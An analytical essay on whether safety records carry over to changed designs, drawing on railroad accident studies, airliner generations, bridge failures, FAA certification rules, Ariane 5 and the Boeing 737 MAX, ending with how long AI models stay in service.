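Accident trends can't show how individual companies learn. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) tested how accident costs per mile of operation at the largest US freight railroads changed between 1975 and 2001 as each railroad and its competitors gained operating experience and had more accidents.

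Baum and Dahlin also compared each railroad's accident rate with its "aspiration level", roughly the rate it considered acceptable. Researchers usually estimate this from a company's past performance and that of its peers. The further a railroad was from its aspiration level, the less it benefited from its own experience and the more it benefited from other railroads'. Baum and Dahlin's explanation is that companies refine what they already do when they are performing about as expected, and look elsewhere for ideas when they aren't.

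Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the industry and described four ways in which a railroad can learn from a failure:

1. It analyses its own accident.
2. It copies what another railroad did after an accident.
3. It adopts recommendations from an outside body that investigated a particular accident.
4. It follows new rules that came from an outside body's analysis of accidents across the industry.

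They found that railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, and that outside recommendations and rules were important to this learning. They conclude that learning from failures is too important to leave to companies alone. Three Mile Island is a good example, because warnings never reached the plant.

### When statistics find learning that isn't there

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) gives a reason to be careful with such studies. A common method uses the numbers of earlier successes and failures to predict whether an attempt will fail. If failure becomes less likely as earlier failures add up, researchers interpret this as learning.

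However, this pattern can also appear in completely random results. Every attempt before anyone has failed is a success, so the first failure must come when the total of successes in that run is at its highest. The same is true of each later run of attempts that ends in a failure. In the calculation, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. To balance this, past failures appear to make it less likely, which looks just like learning from failure.

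To demonstrate this, Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random results, each with a 1% chance of failure. In their example, each past failure seemed to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is more than the entire 1% chance. Running totals also tend to drift instead of staying near an average, so standard tests find "significant" results far too often.

The researchers then applied the method to US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. They found strong evidence that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. They recommend counting only recent failures and leaving out the total number of successes. When they considered only the previous transplant, the next patient's risk was slightly higher if the previous patient had died within a day of surgery.

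Bennett and Snyder list Baum and Dahlin's 2007 study among those that use similar methods, because it includes running totals of both operating experience and accidents. Bennett and Snyder didn't repeat the study, and they accept that its adjustments may reduce the problem. The finding that railroads learned from their own accidents is the most vulnerable, since a railroad's results feed directly into its own totals. Other railroads' accidents don't create the same false pattern, but their total also rises over time, so it can seem to explain improvement that was happening anyway. Dahlin and Baum's later findings would need the same check if they rely on similar totals.

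The list also includes Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study, although its main tests used only the previous three years of accidents, which is closer to what Bennett and Snyder recommend. Bennett and Snyder's objection doesn't affect Evans's trends, because he estimates how the accident rate changed over time without using past accidents to explain it.

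## What happened to safety when designs were replaced

Downer's account of aviation suggests that an industry loses much of what it has learned when it replaces a design. Airliners are a good test of this, because manufacturers have changed the main technology of their jets three times since the 1950s. Each new generation eventually had fewer fatal accidents than the one before, so stable designs can't fully explain why flying became safer. But some new aircraft had poor safety records in their first few years.

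### Four generations of jets

Airbus sorts jets into generations by their technology. These are its latest ten-year averages for each generation. The first two series end early because Airbus leaves out a generation once those jets make fewer than a million flights a year.

| Generation | In service from | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: early jets | 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 | 2.45 | 1981 |
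| 2: better autopilots | 1964 | Boeing 727, early 737s, DC-10 | 1.11 | 2008 |
| 3: electronic displays and navigation computers | 1980 | Boeing 757, later 737s, MD-11 | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4: fly-by-wire | 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 | 2025 |

The fatal accident rate falls by 98% between the first row and the last, but those two figures are 44 years apart, and airports, crew training and air traffic control all improved in that time. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer, because both figures cover 2016–2025. Generation 4 aircraft had less than a third of generation 3's fatal accident rate. They also had fewer hull losses, at 0.10 per million flights against 0.44 for generation 3.

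The fatal accident rates are based on few accidents, roughly seven for generation 4 and nineteen for generation 3, as estimated from Airbus's yearly flight totals. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the rates, but its size depends on how Airbus sorts aircraft into generations.

The comparison depends most on how the Boeing 737 MAX is classified. Airbus puts it in generation 3 with the older 737s, which makes sense for measuring how fly-by-wire affects safety. But the MAX entered service in 2017, so it belongs with the newer aircraft in a test of whether recently introduced aircraft are safer. Its two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. With the MAX in generation 4, the older aircraft's accident rate would be about 2.5 times that of the newer ones, down from about 3.5 times. Counting the 2025 crash of the 787 as well would lower the ratio to a little over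 two.

Generation 4, the newest, still has the best safety record, but Airbus has an interest in that result because its aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025.

### Which accidents the new designs prevented

A general fall in accidents could have many causes, so falls in particular types are more informative. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* gives a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Generation 4 had none in the last decade. Fly-by-wire offers a direct explanation, because the pilot's commands go through a computer that can block any that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far.

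The rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower for generation 3 aircraft than for generation 2. Airbus credits better navigation displays and terrain warning systems. This drop is weaker evidence that new designs improved safety, because airlines could also fit terrain warnings to the aircraft they already had.

In 1975 the FAA ordered US airlines to install ground proximity warning systems. The airlines had been having several accidents a year in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. The number then dropped to zero and stayed there for years, according to *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992) by Weener, a chief engineer at Boeing. Airbus's comparison averages over each generation's whole life, so generation 2's figure includes eleven years before the order. Some of the 87% reduction probably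 came from the warning system, which worked in any aircraft.

New designs were also slow to change the overall accident rate. Weener found that the worldwide hull-loss rate had stayed at about 1.5 per million flights for 15 years, although generations 3 and 4 entered service in that time. The US National Academies reported only a slight improvement in the hull-loss rate of large jets over the two decades to 1996. Airliners last about 25 years, so old aircraft make up much of the fleet long after better ones go on sale.

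### Who flies the old aircraft

Old and new aircraft tend to have different operators. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, found that in some regions passengers faced a higher risk of death on all the airlines that flew there. The *Global Aviation Safety Study*, produced in 2014 by the insurer Allianz with Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, reports that Africa had both the oldest fleet and the poorest safety record. Allianz credits modern aircraft with lowering accident rates. But African states also scored lowest on average in international audits of safety oversight, so the age of the aircraft may explain only part of Africa's poor record.

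Boeing's figures for 1992–2001 show how badly this can distort a comparison. First-generation jets had 27.2 accidents of all kinds per million departures in that decade, compared with 1.5 for the newest group. By then the first-generation jets made only about 1% of all departures, and several of the ones on the 2001 accident list were cargo aircraft. Cargo, charter and other unscheduled flights had about twice the serious accident rate of scheduled passenger flights. Allianz's study mistakenly presents 27.2 as the first-generation jets' accident rate in their first ten years of service, but it is their rate for 1992–2001, when they were old.

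The same figures show that newer designs didn't always have lower accident rates. Early wide-body jets, such as the first 747s and the DC-10, had 5.3 accidents per million departures, while the older and smaller second-generation jets had 2.8. Wide-bodies make longer flights with more people on board, so a count per departure that includes injuries somewhat overstates their risk by comparison.

### The first years of a new type

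The first generation of jets is the clearest case of a bad start. In 1959, US and Canadian airlines had about one fatal jet accident in every 25,000 departures, or 40 per million, according to Allianz. Within ten years the rate was below two per million. Weener attributes the high early rate to jets landing faster, needing longer runways and being harder to handle than the propeller aircraft crews were used to. Engineers and crews had to learn about the aircraft and the new way of flying at the same time.

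Military records show a milder version of this. RAND's *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* found that fighters became more reliable with years of service, as long as maintenance and product improvement continued. It also found that when a company carried over a lot of technical experience from its previous model, this might improve safety at least as much as adding a second engine.

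It is harder to tell how safe later airliners were in their early years. Airbus's chart starts each generation's line in its tenth year, when the average combines the first few flights with many more later ones. An Allianz chart of accident rates by years since introduction prompted a question on an aviation forum, *Are new airliners less safe than older the two first years*. The newest group seemed to start with a higher accident rate than the previous two groups, then fall below two accidents per million departures within a year or two. Another user warned that these rates were based on small numbers. For example, one accident in a new type's first 50,000 flights gives a rate of 20 per million.

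The A320 family allows a better test, because three editions of Boeing's statistics give its total hull losses and its hull-loss rate per departure. Dividing the losses by the rate gives the number of departures, and subtracting each edition's totals from the next edition's allows a separate rate to be calculated for each of three periods. The 2013 figures come from Allianz's reprint of Boeing's table, and the 2025 figures exclude the neo version.

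| Period | Hull losses | Departures | Hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | 9 | About 12.5 million | 0.72 |
| 2002–2013 | 10 | About 67 million | 0.15 |
| 2014–2025 | 13 | About 109 million | 0.12 |

The rate fell by almost 80% after 2001 and has changed little since. The estimate for the first period is uncertain because it is based on nine losses. The rate could have been from roughly 0.3 to 1.4 per million, but even the low end is about twice the later rate.

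The A320's first rivals were the Boeing 737-300 and its two sister versions, which had older controls rather than fly-by-wire. By the end of 2001, these 737s had 0.36 hull losses per million departures, half the A320's rate. With so few accidents, the difference could be luck. But thirteen years after the A320 entered service, this comparison gave no statistical reason to think fly-by-wire was safer.

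The older 737s' rate then doubled, and works out at about 0.75 for 2002–2013. One reason may be that an ageing aircraft is worth less, so insurers write it off after damage they would once have paid to repair. Another may be that the aircraft passed to different airlines. Whatever the reason, a general improvement in aviation safety doesn't fully explain why the A320 improved.

Some new aircraft types start well. Boeing's list for 2001 shows no hull losses for the five newest types, including the 777 and the Airbus A330. But two of the five had made fewer than a million departures each, and by the rule of three, even a million departures without a hull loss can't rule out a rate of 3 per million. By contrast, both crashes of the 737 MAX came within two years of its entry into service.

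Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* argues that computers have lengthened the early period of frequent failures, because it takes longer to discover where the theory behind a design is wrong. These failures are equipment faults, most of which never cause an accident. Overall, the evidence suggests that a new type may be less safe at first than it will become, and sometimes less safe than the aircraft it competes with. The added risk varies a lot and was far larger in 1959 than in the 1990s.

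### How much practice carries over to the next product

Nobody seems to have directly measured what share of safety knowledge passes from one aircraft to its successor. Economists have measured how much easier a new product is to make after making an old one, but they looked at labour, costs or defects rather than accidents.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's labour records for the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took about a sixth as many labour hours as the first, but then the hours began to rise. Demand had slumped, Lockheed had cut production, and in 1978 it added the L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors.

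Benkard explained the rise by letting experience fade over time and letting only part of it apply to the other version. In simplified form, the calculation for each month is:

experience with a version = 0.96 × last month's experience + aircraft of that version built last month + 0.7 × aircraft of the other version built last month

The 0.7 means that Lockheed learned roughly as much about building the new version from making ten of the old one as from making seven of the new one. Benkard considers 0.7 an upper limit on how much experience carries over between two entirely different aircraft, because these versions were very similar and came off the same production line.

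At a monthly retention rate of 0.96, a company that built nothing for a year would keep only 61% of its experience. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience cut labour by 35% to 40%. On those figures, starting a new version with 70% of the old experience would add 25% to 30% to the hours per aircraft, while a year's pause would add 36% to 44%. Lockheed's layoffs and the reshuffling of workers between jobs could therefore add more hours than a moderate change of design.

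Experience carried over less from one generation of memory chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM, a common memory chip, between 1974 and 1992. Early in a chip's life, up to 90% of a factory's output could be faulty, and practice could bring that below 10%. Within a generation, costs fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. But experience with the previous generation made an economically meaningful difference in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven companies entered the market without experience of the older chip and five experienced ones left.

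That result may not hold even for all memory chips. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning between generations was "pervasive" in EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off. How much learning carries over evidently depends on the product, so neither Benkard's 70% nor Irwin and Klenow's two in seven is a safe estimate for other products.

Such learning can be stored in machines and written procedures as well as in workers. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) followed a car assembly plant that had just redesigned both its cars and its assembly line. The plant made three variants of one model, with similar frames and engines but different parts and assembly steps. According to NBER's *Learning by Doing* (2012), average defects per car halved with each tenfold rise in total output, or fell about 19% with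 each doubling. Workers were important in finding improvements but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. The plant had systems for measuring and improving its work, and an improvement to a machine or a written procedure stays when a worker leaves.

Knowledge of how to prevent accidents could carry over to a new design better than production skill does. Much of what Lockheed lost was practised skill at particular tasks, whereas engineers who never worked on an aircraft can learn from an accident report why it failed. But this knowledge could also carry over less well, because factory workers see defects every day, while an airline may not find out for decades that it has forgotten something.

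### Bridges that outgrew past experience

Bridge engineering has long had the opposite problem, with designers keeping the same basic design and trusting it too much. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents in 1977 and picked out a series of major bridge failures, including the Dee (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940). In each case, engineers were using an accepted type of bridge and design method.

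They argued that a factor that was unimportant in small bridges became critical in large ones. Engineers made each bridge a little longer or lighter than the last, and eventually reached a size at which a bridge could fail in a way their calculations left out.

Wind on suspension bridges is the best-known example. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied bridges that had blown down and added stiffening trusses and diagonal cables to his own. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and left out the trusses and cables. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and was less than half as wide relative to its length. Several other bridges of the period had already moved unexpectedly in the wind. Tacoma Narrows collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind a few months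 after it opened.

The Dee Bridge is an early example of a proven-in-use argument going wrong. Its span, at nearly 100 feet, was the longest of its type. The government inspector disliked the design but, according to a historian quoted by Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), passed it "because of the number of apparently successful ones already built". Those bridges were shorter, and their success became weaker evidence of safety as spans grew longer.

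Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures were about 30 years apart, perhaps because that is long enough for a new generation of engineers to no longer know the reasons for the previous generation's rules. They offered the interval only as a point for discussion. The case for it is much weaker than the explanation for why stretched designs fail, because it rests on five dates chosen from a much larger set of accidents. Petroski later used the interval to suggest that a cable-stayed bridge might fail around 2000. None did, and he instead counted London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed alarmingly when it opened that year but didn't fall.

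Similarly, Boeing built the 737 MAX by putting larger engines on a design from the 1960s and adding software to offset their effect on handling. The old design's extensive flying record included no experience of that software. In both crashes, the software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Gradual change has worked well in other cases, including earlier 737s. In the 2013 figures, the original 737s had 1.75 hull losses per million departures, the second series 0.54 and the third 0.27, although the later series also flew when aviation was safer overall. The MD-11, which McDonnell Douglas developed from its DC-10, had a higher rate than the DC-10, at 3.62 compared with 2.94, but its nine losses are too few to show that the newer aircraft was less safe.

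### Knowledge that survives a new design, and evidence that doesn't

Knowledge of why something had failed carried over from one design to the next more easily than other knowledge, as with the Comet's metal fatigue. The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge led engineers to study how wind moves long, slender structures, and they rebuilt the bridge with stiffening trusses.

Standards and test methods carried over too. The order for terrain warnings applied to cockpits from different manufacturers, and a water tank can fatigue-test any fuselage that fits inside it. But an old test can miss a new problem. Before the Passerelle Solferino, a footbridge in Paris, opened in 1999, engineers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous movement. The bridge still swayed sideways under ordinary walkers on its first day and had to close.

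Trained people carry knowledge from one design to the next while they stay. An engineer who remembers why a truss is there can object when someone proposes removing it. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, found that engineers seemed to pay the least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid technical progress, when they probably most needed to learn from them.

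A failure rate doesn't carry over to a very different design the way a known cause of failure does, even if the rate is based on as many departures as the A320's. Engineers can check whether a known cause is present in the new aircraft, but they can't tell from a clean record which features produced it. Using that record therefore requires a separate argument that the new aircraft is similar enough to the old one, and regulators have rules for judging such arguments.

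Airlines had time to build an operating record for generation 4 because the old aircraft kept flying. In 2025, 37 years after the A320 entered service, generation 3 jets still made 41% of flights. Generation 4 had become safer while it was a small part of the fleet, and airlines could have kept buying older designs if it hadn't.

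## Deciding how much old evidence counts for a changed design

When a manufacturer changes a product that has a good safety record, a regulator has to decide how much of that record counts towards the new version. Counting all of it assumes that the change did no harm, while counting none of it wastes relevant evidence. Most rules fall somewhere in between, but they differ on what has to stay the same for the old record to count.

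### When a changed aircraft can keep its certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that changes the design can often amend the old certificate instead of applying for a new one. Under the US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, the changed parts of the aircraft and any parts that the change affects must normally meet current safety standards. The manufacturer can use older standards in three cases:

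- The change doesn't affect that part of the aircraft.
- The change isn't "significant".
- Meeting the current standard would be impractical or would add little safety.

A change is significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) lists pressurising a cabin for the first time and operating a land-based aircraft from water as examples. A manufacturer needs a new certificate if the change is so extensive that most of the old evidence no longer applies.

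An older version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations let manufacturers choose between current standards and those in the original certificate, which could be decades old. The FAA (2000) tightened the rule because fewer products were completely new designs and more were old designs with multiple changes. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) later explained that small changes had added up to significant differences from the original product.

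Manufacturers now have to add up related changes. If an aircraft has already become 3% and then 4% heavier under its old standards, the FAA treats a further 5% increase as one of about 12%. Unaltered parts can also count as affected. For example, a new fuel tank can change how fuel moves through the whole system, including the old tanks.

The FAA can allow an exception to a newer standard on the basis of a good flying record, but it wants enough data, and the data have to be relevant to the hazard. Its example is a fuel valve for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power when the main engines are off. A newer standard requires an indicator that shows the crew the valve's position. The manufacturer could argue that the indicator would add little, because the same valve had worked acceptably over more than 100 million cycles on earlier aircraft and the new aircraft would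 warn the crew if it failed.

An old record can also count against a new aircraft. In another of the FAA's examples, fuel tanks had exploded 18 times in 200 million departures, and a manufacturer expected to build more than 2,000 aircraft, each making five flights a day. At the old rate, a fleet of 2,000 would have an explosion about every three years. In this example, the FAA therefore allows no exception to the newer fuel-tank standard.

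### Other rules for judging similarity

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is stricter and accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system used under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too harsh. They accept that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but point out that this is rare. Experience with a slightly different version is only a little less relevant, but working out how much less is difficult.

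The 2003 edition of the European standard for railway signalling, as Schäbe and Braband quote it, suggests one million hours of operation for equipment in the two highest of four safety grades. It also suggests at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed records of even minor changes. The standard doesn't explain where the numbers come from.

By the rule of three, a million hours without a dangerous failure shows only that the rate is probably below three per million hours. In the Therac-25 calculation, the lowest grade required 300,000 hours. Each grade is ten times as strict as the one below, so the third would require 30 million hours and the fourth 300 million. The million hours can therefore support a claim for those two grades only alongside a lot of other evidence.

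Some rules require a comparison of the whole product's safety rather than a set amount of use. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites French railway law, which requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what existed before. A new signalling system could therefore, in principle, be worse in one respect if it were better in others.

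The other is 510(k), the US procedure in which a manufacturer has to show that a new medical device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device generally needs the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The older device may itself have reached the market through such a comparison, so small differences can accumulate from one device to the next. The FAA tries to prevent the same problem by adding up weight increases.

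### How a small doubt can swamp a long record

All of these rules rely on some version of the claim, held with a stated level of confidence, that a new system fails no more often than the one it replaces. Littlewood and colleagues asked how much this **no-worse-than claim** proves.

Suppose assessors know that the old system fails with probability p each time it is used. Their confidence that the new system is no worse is c. If they are right, the new system's failure probability is at most p. If they are wrong, it could be anything up to 1, because they have made no claim about how bad the new system would be in that case. So the new system's expected failure probability is at most

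c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

If the old system fails once in a million uses and the assessors are 99% confident, the limit is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01

That limit is 1%, or 10,000 times the old system's failure probability. Almost all of it comes from the assessors' doubt about whether the new system is at least as good as the old one, so it would still be 1% even if the old system never failed. To lower the limit to two in a million, the assessors would have to put the chance that the new system is worse at only about one in a million.

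The limit is so high because it allows for a new system that fails every time. Engineers would rarely consider that likely, but a no-worse-than claim doesn't rule it out. They need to know more about how bad the new system could be, and even a short trial is enough, since a system that always fails can't pass a single test.

The table below continues the example using Littlewood and colleagues' method. It shows the highest expected failure probability after the new system has worked a given number of times without failing.

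| Uses without a failure | Highest expected failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,001 |
| 10 | 354 |
| 100 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

After 1,000 successful uses, the most worrying possibility is that the new system fails about once in 1,000 uses. It would then fail a thousand times as often as the old one, but would still have had a 37% chance of completing the trial without a failure.

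An observer who knew nothing about either system would expect about 1,000 failures per million after the same trial, roughly 200 times as many as an observer who could use the old record. The benefit of the old record depends on the 99% being justified and on the trial being typical of real use.

### Where the confidence could come from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on a no-worse-than claim in practice. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could support one, along with reasons to doubt each:

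- **Better development methods.** The manufacturer builds the new system to the same specification with methods that usually produce fewer faults. But this particular system could be an unusually poor result of a good process, or the old one an unusually good result of a worse process.
- **Fixing known faults.** The new system is the old one with some defects removed. Assessors could estimate their doubt from how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable.
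- **Adding protection.** Engineers keep the old system and add an independent monitor that can also make it safe. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so it can't be worse, however reliable the old one was. The remaining doubt is that the monitor could cause trouble of its own.

The third kind is usually the strongest because it doesn't require knowing how reliable the old system was. British railways did something similar when they added TPWS to their existing signals.

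Being more specific about the old system can also help. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessors are 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Even after 10,000 successful tests, the worst-case expectation for the new system is still about one failure in 1,000, because "no worse" allows it to be just as bad as the old one. Someone who ignored the old system would expect about one failure in 10,000.

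If the assessors can also justify a 50% belief that the old system has no faults at all, the worst-case expectation after 10,000 tests drops to 37 failures per million. Like the airliner calculation by Rushby and colleagues, this result depends heavily on believing that a system has no faults, which is hard to justify from operating experience alone.

### Why the old record is an optimistic starting point

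Littlewood and colleagues show that applying beliefs about an old system to a new one, then updating them as tests come in, can be too optimistic even when the new system really is no worse. Assessors who are certain that it is no worse might take this shortcut, which seems cautious.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 uses. The new system then works 1,000 times without failing. A system that failed once in 100 uses would have almost no chance of doing that, so assessors who took the shortcut would conclude that the new system is almost certainly perfect and expect about one failure in 2.3 million uses.

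But "no worse" allows other possibilities. If the old system fails once in 100 uses, the new one might fail once in 780, which would give it a 28% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Allowing for this possibility raises the expected failure rate to about one in 3,600, more than 600 times what the shortcut gives. The shortcut underestimates the failure rate because it ignores partial improvement, which makes the remaining faults harder to find.

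The error is often smaller. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure probability averages about one in 1,000, but the assessors are unsure of its exact value. After 100,000 successful tests of the new system, the shortcut gives about 9 failures per million and the cautious calculation gives 26.

### Using winter driving as evidence about summer driving

Similar mathematics applies if the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count "scenarios", short sequences of events on the road, and ask how confident an assessor can be that the car will fail in no more than one in 1,000 of them in spring and summer.

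In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. That makes the old evidence worth about 12% as much as the same amount of new evidence. This exchange rate depends on several assumptions:

- The car itself, including its software, doesn't change.
- It has no failures in either season.
- Before counting any of this driving, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season.
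- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

The 90% is based partly on difficult scenarios making up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving. This is a sensible reason to expect summer to be safer, but 90% can't be calculated from it. The car might also badly handle a summer situation that the assessor hadn't classed as difficult, such as low sun or crowds of cyclists.

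With 200 summer scenarios already complete, the first 1,000 winter scenarios raise the assessor's confidence from about 84% to 90%. More winter driving adds little after that, because the assessor's confidence has a limit that depends on their original beliefs.

The example uses chosen numbers rather than records from real cars, so 12% is not a general rule. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to extend the method to changes in the car itself, such as software updates. These changes are harder to judge because there is no record of everything an update changed, whereas weather records can show that summer has less rain.

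### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after liftoff because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband count 116 Ariane 4 launches between 1988 and 2003. Three failed, none because of this software.

The software was part of the system that tracked the rocket's position and movement. It converted some measurements into a different number format, and if a number was too large for that format, the computer would stop with an error unless the programmers had added protection. Protection used processing time, and the programmers had to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They protected four variables and left three unprotected because they thought those three either could not get too large or had a wide safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal movement.

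Engineers then reused the whole system on Ariane 5 and, because it had such a good record, tested it less than they would have tested a new one. But Ariane 5 followed a different path and accelerated faster horizontally, which made the unprotected number too large. The main computer and its backup ran the same software, so both crashed. They then sent out diagnostic data, which the autopilot treated as the rocket's real position and speed.

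The Ariane 4 record was fairly small. By the rule of three, even 116 flights without a failure of this software would show only that it probably failed on fewer than 2.6% of flights. Another thousand Ariane 4 launches would have made the record look much better, but none would have produced the value that crashed Ariane 5's computers. A single realistic simulation of Ariane 5's path probably would have produced it.

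Ariane 5 also makes the worst case in Littlewood and colleagues' formula seem more plausible. The software would have failed on every flight that followed Ariane 5's path, so its failure probability really did rise from very low to 1. Littlewood and colleagues describe the mistake as a misplaced belief that the new rocket was no more demanding for the software than the old one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

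The 737 had an operating record of about 50 years when the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. The MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing amended the existing certificate, so the MAX had to meet some standards from 1967 and some current ones.

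Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of the MAX's larger engines. MCAS could push the nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing wanted to emphasise how similar the MAX was to earlier 737s because airlines wanted their existing pilots to fly it with little extra training. In a 2013 internal document, Boeing employees proposed describing MCAS outside the company as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. They worried that calling it a new function could lead to more certification work and training.

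Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It first designed the system for tight turns at high speed and later modified it for low speeds, which made it much more aggressive, according to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). JATR was a review team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. It asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the possible side effects of that change. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reported that the review also found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the FAA received.

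On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots what to do if the stabilizer, which MCAS used to push the nose down, moved without their command. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

In December, the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that without a correction to MCAS there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The estimate depended on how often the sensor fails and how often pilots recover in time, and the agency had little experience of either with MCAS. The MAX had already had one fatal crash in its first 17 months of service, a rate that would lead to 21 in thirty years, and far more as the fleet grew. But one crash is so little evidence that the true rate could easily have been many times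 lower, so the record couldn't show whether the estimate was reasonable.

An average over several decades also didn't much help the FAA decide whether to let the aircraft fly for the next few months. The FAA knew of a serious fault that could affect every MAX, and it was relying on pilots to handle it correctly until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

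The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety problem. The second was that MCAS could reset and push the nose down repeatedly.

JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule for changed aircraft. The rule worked for separate changes but didn't adequately address their combined effects, how the aircraft's systems worked together, or how pilots would respond. For example, a faulty sensor became far more dangerous once MCAS, software that earlier 737s didn't have, could act on its readings. JATR members recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs a new certificate.

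In July 2026, CPR ARC, a committee advising the FAA, proposed new definitions for the rule (*Addendum to Final Report*, 2026). Under the current guidance, a manufacturer needs a new certificate if "most" of the old evidence doesn't apply to the changed aircraft. The committee would require one only if the manufacturer had to produce "nearly all" of the evidence again, for example after replacing four wing-mounted engines with two. It appears that this would make new certificates rarer, and an aircraft like the MAX would probably still qualify for an amended one.

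## What changes and what persists between AI model generations

The argument that AI can't learn from operating experience assumes, broadly correctly, that developers replace models quickly and that each new model behaves differently. But models stay in service longer than the pace of new releases suggests, and some failures recur in successive models.

### How long a model stays in service

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic says it has started to phase out most of its models around a year after release. OpenAI's models tend to last a little longer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, will shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and two versions of GPT-4o from 2024 will shut down in January 2027, after more than two years. These dates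 apply to companies that build their own products on the models.

Developers release new models much faster than they retire old ones. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about eight weeks apart, and all five are still available. Airlines also fly old and new aircraft types side by side, though for decades rather than months. Researchers can run the same test on several models while they are all available, but they can't run it on a model that has been retired, which Anthropic lists among the downsides of retiring models.

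Models also change while they are in service. OpenAI offers one called "chat-latest", which is roughly whatever model ChatGPT is using at the time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released it on 28 May 2026 and changed the model behind the name on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, then three days old, worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, in line with Schäbe and Braband's rule for components with a bug fixed.

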